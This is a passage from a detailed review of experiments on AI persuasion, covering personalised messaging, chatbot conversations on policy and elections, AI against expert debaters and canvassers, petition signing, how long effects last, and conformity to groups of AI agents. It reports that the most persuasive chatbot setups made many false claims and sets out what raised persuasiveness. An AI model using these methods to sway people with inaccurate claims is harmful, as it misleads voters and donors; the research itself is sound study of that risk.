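The eleven individual comparisons fit this picture fairly well. Their estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94, and four had intervals that excluded zero. The two highest, 0.89 and 0.94, came from open models whose replies a reward model had selected. This could mean that tailoring works better when a system has learned from people's actual responses. The pattern is weak, though, because the interval for the 0.89 estimate runs from 0.02 to 1.77, and the same technique with commercial models gave 0.78 in one experiment and 0.35 in another.

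By the earlier arithmetic, a campaign would get a gain of this size if message A moved the two groups by 8.9 and 8.1 points and message B moved them by 8.1 and 8.9. The true differences between people may be larger, since a chatbot that often guesses wrongly about what suits someone will capture only part of the possible gain.

Another reason to read 0.43 narrowly is that the "generic" chatbot could also adapt to what participants typed. If someone wrote that they opposed a policy because of its cost, it could respond to that objection. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of having information *in advance*, on top of whatever the model learned during the conversation. They did not measure how much of a conversation's effect comes from answering a person's own objections, which is arguably tailoring too.

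The estimate also explains why so many smaller studies disagree. Based on the standard errors in these experiments, a researcher would need more than 40,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.43 points. Nearly every other study of tailoring is far too small for this. When a small study finds a clear benefit, either tailoring works much better in the situation it tested or the result is due to chance.

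### Donations, advertisements and heartbeats

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured persuasion with real money rather than survey attitudes, which cost nothing to change. Participants in the United States saw six short social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a bonus of 10 cents between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, political side and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half.

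In the first experiment, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, the average tailored post received 13.7 per cent of the 10-cent bonus and the average generic post 11.1 per cent. The tailored posts therefore raised about 23 per cent more, a difference of roughly a quarter of a cent. Because the six charities were competing for the same bonus, some of the gain probably came at the expense of the other posts on the page. A charity whose appeal arrives alone might see a smaller benefit, or none.

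It isn't clear what changed between the two experiments. Both used the same AI-written posts, but the human writers were different. Behavioural science students and graduates wrote for the first experiment. For the second, Caffier and colleagues recruited ordinary people, asked them to write for someone like themselves and offered $10 to those who wrote the ten best posts. Perhaps these writers knew what would appeal to people like them, but this is a guess, because the statistical test found no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

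Few advertising studies have measured the effect of tailoring itself. Meguellati and colleagues had 400 people compare advertisements by language models with advertisements by human experts, all tailored to openness or neuroticism. People preferred the AI versions 51.1 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, 800 people compared advertisements that used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and they preferred the AI versions 59.1 per cent of the time. Both studies compared AI with human writers, so neither measures how much tailoring helps. The results do show that a model can tailor about as well as a professional, so a campaign would save money by using one even if the tailoring had no effect.

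Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two conversations, the model received the readings after each turn. Participants did not know they were giving the model this data until the researchers told them halfway through the experiment.

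When participants did not know about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when the chatbot used sensing. This is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than twenty times the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

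Such a large effect from 24 people would be surprising even in a well-controlled experiment, and the interval is wide, from about 1 to 18 points on the stretched scale. The effect may also have a simpler explanation than the model's use of the sensor readings. In the conversations with sensing, the model was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while in the others it had neither the readings nor the instructions. Its style differed too, with question marks in 68 per cent of its replies with sensing and 92 per cent without. Participants may have found the chatbot more convincing because it asked fewer questions. Giving the model the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat readings would help to show whether the person's own readings mattered.

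### What a wrong profile costs

Real campaigns work with outdated, incomplete or guessed data, so the effect of a wrong profile matters nearly as much as that of a right one. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, wrongly tailored messages moved opinion by 3.12 points and generic ones by 6.20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Wrongly tailored messages about NATO had almost no effect.

Caffier and colleagues found a similar penalty in readers' ratings, but only for posts by the AI. In their second experiment, readers rated its generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored posts 4.93 and its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. For human writers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that GPT-4.5 followed the profile more closely than people did, so a young atheist, for example, could tell that a post was written for an elderly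 churchgoer. Wrong tailoring did not reliably reduce the share of the bonus that posts received. In the same experiment, wrongly tailored posts received 11.0 per cent and generic posts 11.1 per cent.

These results allow a rough estimate of how accurate a campaign's data must be before tailoring is worthwhile:

Break-even accuracy = (generic − wrongly tailored) ÷ (correctly tailored − wrongly tailored)

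In the example with two groups, this is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 50 per cent. With the donations in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment it is only 4 per cent, because a wrong profile barely reduced donations there. With Hackenburg and Margetts' averages it is 180 per cent, which is impossible, so even perfect data would not have made tailoring worthwhile. All of these inputs are uncertain, and the experiments used severe errors. Caffier and colleagues gave people roughly the opposite of their own profile, whereas a voter database is more likely to have one or two facts wrong. But a campaign that already has a strong generic message should probably get good evidence about its readers before replacing that message with a tailored one.

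### Why the results disagree

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describe the benefits of microtargeting as "well-established". Hackenburg and Margetts concluded that the influence of current models may lie in their generic messages instead. Both views have experiments behind them, and much of the conflict comes from what each experiment compared and measured:

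| Study | Tailored version compared with | Outcome | Result for tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Best single advertisement | Support for a policy | Up to 70% more effective |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Random advertisement | View of Joe Biden | Effect only among the unaligned |
| Simchon and colleagues | Poorly matched advertisement | Rated persuasiveness | Small gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message | Support for a policy | 1.37 points lower, possibly chance |
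| Salvi and colleagues | Human debater | Agreement after a debate | Ahead in about two thirds of debates |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Same chatbot without the data | Agreement with a position | 0.43 points higher |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Generic post | Share of a 10-cent bonus | 2.6 percentage points higher |
| Wei and colleagues | Chatbot without readings or instructions | Opinion on a seven-point scale | 0.57 points higher |

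The choice of comparison is probably the most important reason the results differ. Some of the larger effects come from studies that compared tailored messages with mismatched ones or with a human, and a few studies used even looser comparisons. Caffier and colleagues cite a preprint in which personalised conversations with a chatbot raised charitable donations, but the comparison group had talked to it about an unrelated topic. Any decent appeal for money, personalised or not, would look effective by that comparison. The choice of comparison cannot explain all the large effects, though, because Tappin and colleagues used the strictest one and found a large gain.

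The kind of data could also matter. The studies by Matz and Simchon and their colleagues used psychological traits and found benefits, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political facts and found none. Age or occupation may be a poor guide to which argument someone will like. But the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had explained in their own words why they held their view. That should be more useful to a persuader than either kind of data, yet advance information still added less than a point. The message to the nurse uses knowledge of this kind. If a good generic message raised support for the tax by 8.5 points among people like her, the British result suggests that a message mentioning the clinic would raise it by about 8.9.

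The *added* value of tailoring differs less between single messages and conversations than one might expect. Hackenburg and Margetts thought the benefit might be larger in dialogue. The later British experiments do find a benefit where the earlier single-message study did not, but their estimate of 0.43 points lies well inside that study's interval, so the results are compatible.

Ratings of persuasiveness are a bigger problem, and studies that measure only ratings should count for less. Tailored text can seem apt to readers without changing their minds. This seems to have happened in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, where participants recognised messages as suited to people like them. When Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, ratings of the chatbot fell, but its effect on participants' opinions did not clearly change. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, the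 correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was 0.38, so ratings give some information about behaviour but leave most of it unexplained.

Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly implemented personalisation, so pooling the studies would not yet settle whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive.

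Feedback from earlier audiences may explain why tailoring produced a large gain for video advertisements but a small one for chatbots. Tappin and colleagues' system had learned from thousands of people which advertisement worked on whom. Most of the language models had a description of the reader but no record of how similar readers had responded. The reward models in the British experiments did have such a record, and they produced the two largest gains there. If tailoring depends on feedback, political campaigns are badly placed to do it. Rand points out that a company selling widgets can see who bought one and improve its targeting, whereas a campaign rarely finds out whose opinion it changed. The operator of a chatbot that people use every day is better placed, since users often tell the chatbot what they think.

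## Experiments on persuasive conversations with a chatbot

In the British experiments on tailoring, a chatbot with no advance information about its reader moved opinion by 8.5 points, and personal data added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also used those experiments to find out what else made the chatbots persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from people who talked to 19 models about 707 political issues.

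Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation ran to seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. The smaller American study *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversation, but its effects were so small that an advantage of 40 or 50 per cent would be only 1 or 2 points, which it could easily have missed.

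### Size, training and instructions

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with about 1.6 more points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. That difference is larger than the 3.2 points the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The two versions differed in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI had not designed the change as a test of persuasion, and outsiders can't see what it involved.

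Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models specifically to persuade. One method taught open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate some of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other method used the reward model described in the previous section and added 2.3 points to the open models. They report that a small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selecting among them to make much difference.

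A small organisation could therefore have its own persuasive chatbot, outside the control of any large AI company, but it would still need the data. The reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Collecting that many at $2.39 each, the price paid on Prolific in the earlier cost study, would cost about $135,000.

The instructions given to a model affected its persuasiveness about as much as the reward model did. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, an increase of 27 per cent. The next best of the eight instructions was 1.4 points better than the basic one. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which restates a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies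 on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

### Information density and accuracy

The researchers attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness among all conditions and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

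The extra claims can't fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion. The reward model increased the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation in the open models, which at 0.3 points each is worth about a third of a point, but persuasion rose by 2.3 points. The reward model presumably also selected replies that were better in some other way, perhaps because their claims were more relevant.

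Accuracy was lower in many of the conditions that persuaded best. Overall, 81 per cent of claims passed a check by a model with access to web search, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. The instruction to use facts reduced that share:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
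| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

These percentages don't reflect the change in the number of claims. If GPT-4o makes 10 claims and 78 per cent are accurate, the listener hears about 8 true claims and 2 false ones. With 25 claims at 62 per cent, the listener hears about 15 true claims and 10 false ones. The instruction therefore roughly doubled the number of true claims and quadrupled the number of false ones. David Rand, a senior author on the study, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model which runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws".

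False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but that test is weak because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions gives stronger evidence, since those with more false claims were no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account. Training on persuasive conversations also raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making the model less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore looks like a side effect of pushing models to say more, and a developer who worked on accuracy might be able to reduce it.

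A campaign that cared only about winning would have little reason to take that trouble. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personal data would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. If the campaign for the sales tax used such a chatbot on the retired nurse, she would hear about seven false claims about clinics and roads in about ten minutes, and finding out which claims were false could take her an evening.

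### Voters in three countries

People may be harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have barely thought about. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

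*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, which Rand called "shockingly large".

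The researchers also asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian Magazine reported a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points, though only about 500 people took part. Most Americans had known of Trump for years, while few had probably thought much about psychedelics policy, so the pattern suggests that chatbots are most persuasive on subjects people know little about. Scientific American also reported that less politically informed people were the easiest to persuade, which is consistent with this explanation. The explanation fits the Canadian and Polish results less well, since the candidates there were well known by election time.

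A person can feel ten points warmer towards a candidate without changing their vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand as saying that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle attributes the gap between warmth and votes to the chatbot making people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own.

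Facts mattered here as well. Waldron reports that the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the models had instructions to stay factual, so a campaign manager who asked only for honest arguments could still spread falsehoods.

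### Models that do worse with more facts

Chen and colleagues gave the British instruction, word for word, to newer models, and overall it made no difference. The earlier British and American results had suggested that a persuader should simply ask for more facts.

The two experiments that found chatbots more persuasive than campaign videos involved 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's models were clearly less persuasive when told to use facts. GPT-4.1 raised support for its position by 17.1 percentage points with a plain instruction and by 12.7 with the facts instruction. For GPT-5 the figures were 20.4 and 11.0. Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were slightly more persuasive with the facts instruction, but in the first and more precise experiment those gains were under one point, so they may be due to chance.

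To see what the models were doing differently, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Named sources and numbers had no association with changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when given the plain instruction. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A chatbot may well suggest a phone call only after somebody has changed their mind, in which case the persuasion led to the call to action.

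The newer models may already use plenty of facts, so that asking for more crowds out other tactics that work. The conversations give this some support, since models with the plain instruction appealed more to moral values. Differences in study design might also matter. Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy on two prominent issues in American politics, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues averaged a 0–100 scale over hundreds of issues. Chen and colleagues also question the test in which Lin and colleagues banned facts, because the ban may have made the model worse at conversation in general.

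The chatbots may have outperformed the campaign videos partly because they had more of people's time. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. This is an advantage for a campaign if people will give a chatbot that time, but the comparison doesn't show that a minute with a chatbot is more persuasive than a minute of video.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

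Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09, though individual results varied widely. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. A human with enough time can write 200 words as well as a model can, so these comparisons did not measure any advantage the models gain from writing faster.

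In live conversation speed counts for a lot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who typed to either a person or a model without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policies, and the researchers went to some lengths to find good human opponents:

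| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
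| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament had four rounds and 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue about. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000. The debaters and tournament performers could earn a further bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI.

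The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the human groups. None of the 318 estimates for individual laypeople and debaters was higher than the AI's average.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

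The second experiment also tested the AI when it was slowed to the debaters' pace and its messages were cut to about 55 words. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With both limits in place, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants felt they had learned less from it and found its arguments weaker, though they found it more human. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could barely tell when their partner had made things up.

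This is good evidence that volume produces the AI's lead, but the test changed speed and length together, so it can't show which matters more. The chat rules also held the humans back by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or starting to type while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaign worker could do.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who makes many claims may also be more likely to mention the one that matters to the listener. This third reason would also help explain why personal data adds so little. A chatbot that makes 37 claims about the sales tax will probably mention clinic hours, whether or not it knows that the nurse has complained about them.

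Campaign texts are usually short, and a chatbot that has to keep its replies to a few lines may be no more persuasive than a skilled human volunteer. It would still be far cheaper than a world champion debater, and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

### From opinions to petitions and donations

Most of these experiments measured people's stated opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14,779 British adults would act. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as electoral reform or child poverty. Signing required their name, email address and consent to further emails. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

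In the first of two experiments, the persuasive chatbots raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind it. In the second experiment, which used newer models and different instructions, the chatbots raised the share who signed by 19.7 points.

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. So few conditions can't rule out a moderate correlation, because the interval around the first figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. Clearer evidence comes from the second experiment, where giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting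 signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model choose freely among all the strategies added 23.7.

A likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. If the nurse already favours the sales tax, more facts about it won't make her much more likely to vote, but a chatbot that asks which day she will vote and how she will get there might. The experiments that rank persuaders by how much they change opinions may therefore be a poor guide to who would be best at getting supporters to vote.

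The AI's lead over humans persisted at least for donations. In the fourth experiment of the study of expert persuaders, 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

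The AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers, although the ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated much more precisely. The canvassers also had to work by text, without the voice and face that would help them on a doorstep, and giving away a pound one has just received is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

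### How long the effects last

Much of the effect of a single conversation fades within weeks. In the British experiments on 707 issues, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month among the American voters. In the earlier study of campaign costs, about 5 of 13 points remained after five weeks. These proportions are similar, considering how much the topics and models varied.

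The study of expert persuaders followed people for longer. In September 2026, 2,782 of its participants rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

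The shift in people's views seems to fade more slowly after the first month. About a seventh of it is estimated to remain after five months. If people kept losing three fifths of the remaining shift every month, as they do in the first, only 1 per cent would be left. Some people probably go back to their old view fairly quickly while a few keep the new one.

How much this matters depends partly on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Ten conversations that each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points would have a total effect of 19 points if they did, but only about 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. These experiments can't distinguish between the two possibilities, and Hackenburg and colleagues identify this as a question for future work. Timing also matters, because a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election gets nearly the full effect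 and doesn't need it to last beyond the vote.

### Paid participants and ordinary voters

These randomised experiments are strong evidence that the conversations caused the changes, but much weaker evidence of how large the changes would be elsewhere. The participants had signed up for surveys and were paid to hold a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the study of expert persuaders. Few people have such conversations with a political chatbot in ordinary life.

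The AI's lead over humans may also depend on attention, so it might not carry over to settings where people read less carefully. The lead came from long messages full of claims, which participants had a reason to read. A voter who reads only the first few lines of each reply in effect shortens the chatbot's messages to human length, and when the chatbot was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters.

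Some participants may also have reported a change of opinion to please the researchers. This is plausible in the elections study, where people knew the chatbot was supposed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people who were only being polite would be unlikely to remain persuaded months later. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could be a mixture of politeness and real changes that faded, and the follow-up can't separate the two.

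Participants in the experiments also heard only the chatbot's arguments, whereas the nurse would hear from opponents of the sales tax too, and might talk about it with her neighbour. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots and reached the same people, their effects might largely cancel out. The largest changes would then come where only one side had a chatbot, or where only one side could get people to talk to it.

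## Experiments on groups of AI voices and on AI writing suggestions

In the conversation experiments, one chatbot argued with one person, and it was generally more persuasive when it made more claims. The forty emails to the councillor added a second kind of pressure, from the number of people who seemed to be writing. To measure that pressure separately, an experiment has to keep the arguments the same and change only the number of voices.

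### The same arguments from more agents

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a single AI agent with groups of agents in an early experiment with 94 people. Each person discussed two questions in an online chat: whether to allow self-driving cars on roads, and whether violent video games make young people violent. The researchers randomly assigned each person to talk to one, three or five agents, and told everyone that the agents were AIs. The agents took the participant's side on one question and the opposite side on the other. A single agent gave all the arguments in a fixed order, while three or five agents took turns giving the same ones.

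When the agents disagreed with the participant, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while one agent moved them 0.16 points away from its side. The difference of 0.67 equals about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, though the reported spreads imply a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 23. Three agents were more persuasive than one on the question about video games, but not on the one about self-driving cars.

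Five agents did not move opinions significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents may have caused reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed. This is plausible and would fit Asch's finding that a majority gains little influence after the third member. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between five agents and one.

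Song and colleagues also asked participants about the two kinds of conformity. Participants with five agents rated normative influence, such as feeling that they had to agree, 0.7 to 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with one agent. Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly. When asked directly, one person in the one-agent group reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One person compared the agents to a high school clique. About a third of each group found the opposing arguments convincing.

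Song and colleagues think participants saw the agents as one system repeating itself. If so, participants were right not to treat the agents' agreement as extra evidence, even though they felt outnumbered. In the earlier formula for independent voices, this amounts to assuming a correlation close to 1.

Two details of the experiment may have exaggerated this feeling of pressure. A host agent told participants that the others all agreed, which is blunter than what people would see in a real comment thread. The five-agent group was also nearly seven years younger on average than the one-agent group, and its younger members reported more pressure. On the topic of self-driving cars, the age difference could account for about a third of the gap in pressure between the two groups.

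### Questions with a right answer

Agreement among advisers should matter more as evidence when a question has a correct answer. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 260 people in Japan, who knew their advisers were AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one of three kinds: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. For each case, they gave an answer, read the predictions and reasons of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, and participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time.

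Adding AIs to the panel did not make people significantly more likely to change their answer. On the income task, people who initially disagreed with the advice switched 54 per cent of the time with one AI, 64 per cent with three and 60 per cent with five. How far the AIs agreed with one another was much more important. The table shows how often people switched to the majority's answer when the panel had five members:

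| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter clearly weakened the majority's influence on two of the three tasks. On the income task, the fall from 88 to 74 per cent could be due to chance.

Unanimous panels were right more often, so following them was usually sensible, but people also followed them when they were wrong. On the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer was correct kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs disagreed with them, and 60 per cent of the time when one AI agreed with them. Easy cases may explain some of the effect of unanimity, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomise when the AIs agreed. The AIs probably agreed more often on easy cases, where participants who had made a mistake might have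 noticed it on a second look.

Tsuchiya and Baba take their results as evidence of informational conformity, contrary to what Song and colleagues found. Participants' ratings of the pressure they felt support this interpretation, averaging only 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6 with no clear increase for larger panels. So does a second experiment with 88 more people, in which giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to how often people switched. If social discomfort had caused the switching, these changes should have made it more frequent.

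Tsuchiya and Baba's direct test is less convincing. They checked whether people who switched more often also felt more pressure or thought the AIs were more intelligent. Only three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some participants also wrote that they had simply counted votes.

Counting the AIs' votes would have misled participants somewhat. All the AIs came from one random forest, a collection of simple prediction rules that a computer had derived from the same 500 cases. The AIs therefore probably shared many of their mistakes, and participants had no good way to tell how many.

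In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared factual and value questions in one experiment. Their 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed one question of each kind in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. The participants seem to have known that the agents were AI, and some suspected that the replies were scripted. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. The last condition began the same way, but the two supporters then changed sides one after the other.

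Unanimous opposition produced the fastest and largest changes on factual claims. Differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent on value questions. This fits the idea that people use agreement as evidence when a question has a right answer. When the supporters gradually changed sides, participants ended up more confident than they did with a lone dissenter, although some found the unexplained changes suspicious.

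These "largest changes" include shifts both towards and away from the agents' view. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the overall effect of unanimous opposition just missed statistical significance. Of the 41 people who faced it on a factual claim, 10 moved steadily towards the agents, 7 became firmer in their original view, and 24 went back and forth. A group that sounds coordinated can apparently push some people further from its view.

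The councillor has to decide both kinds of question. Whether the closure would delay deliveries is a factual question, and forty residents who agree on the answer might reasonably persuade her. She also has to decide how much weight to give delivery drivers against pedestrians. That is a question of values, and the emails would have to influence her mainly by making her feel outnumbered.

### Mixed groups of people and AI

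An AI agent in a real community would be one member among many, and it and the people there would influence each other. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a coordination game. Each group of 24 players saw the same abstract shape, made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, every player described the shape in one sentence, saw a random partner's description, and earned more money the more similar the two descriptions were. The human players were students at universities in China. They knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs there were.

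The researchers measured how similar the final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical:

| AI agents in the group | Students | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

Three agents helped the students agree on a description of the students' own kind, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". Eight or twelve agents made agreement harder. With eighteen, the group agreed about as well as with three, but on the agents' kind of description, with words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". With eight or more agents, students moved further towards the agents' starting descriptions than the agents moved towards the students'.

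The students did this although they disliked descriptions that seemed to come from an AI. After the game, each student reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, with length and similarity held constant. But it rose by 0.23 points for each standard deviation by which a description was closer to the group's average. Being about two standard deviations closer to that average could therefore offset the effect of seeming AI-written.

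The two findings are compatible because students disliked individual descriptions but were influenced by the group as a whole. The agents all ran on the same model, so their descriptions were very similar from the start, and they changed them less than the students did. With enough agents, the group's average was close to the agents' descriptions. A student who preferred "rabbit" then kept meeting partners who wrote about triangles, and lost money each time. Students in the group with eighteen agents agreed less with their group's final description than students in the group with three, so they were going along with it without being convinced.

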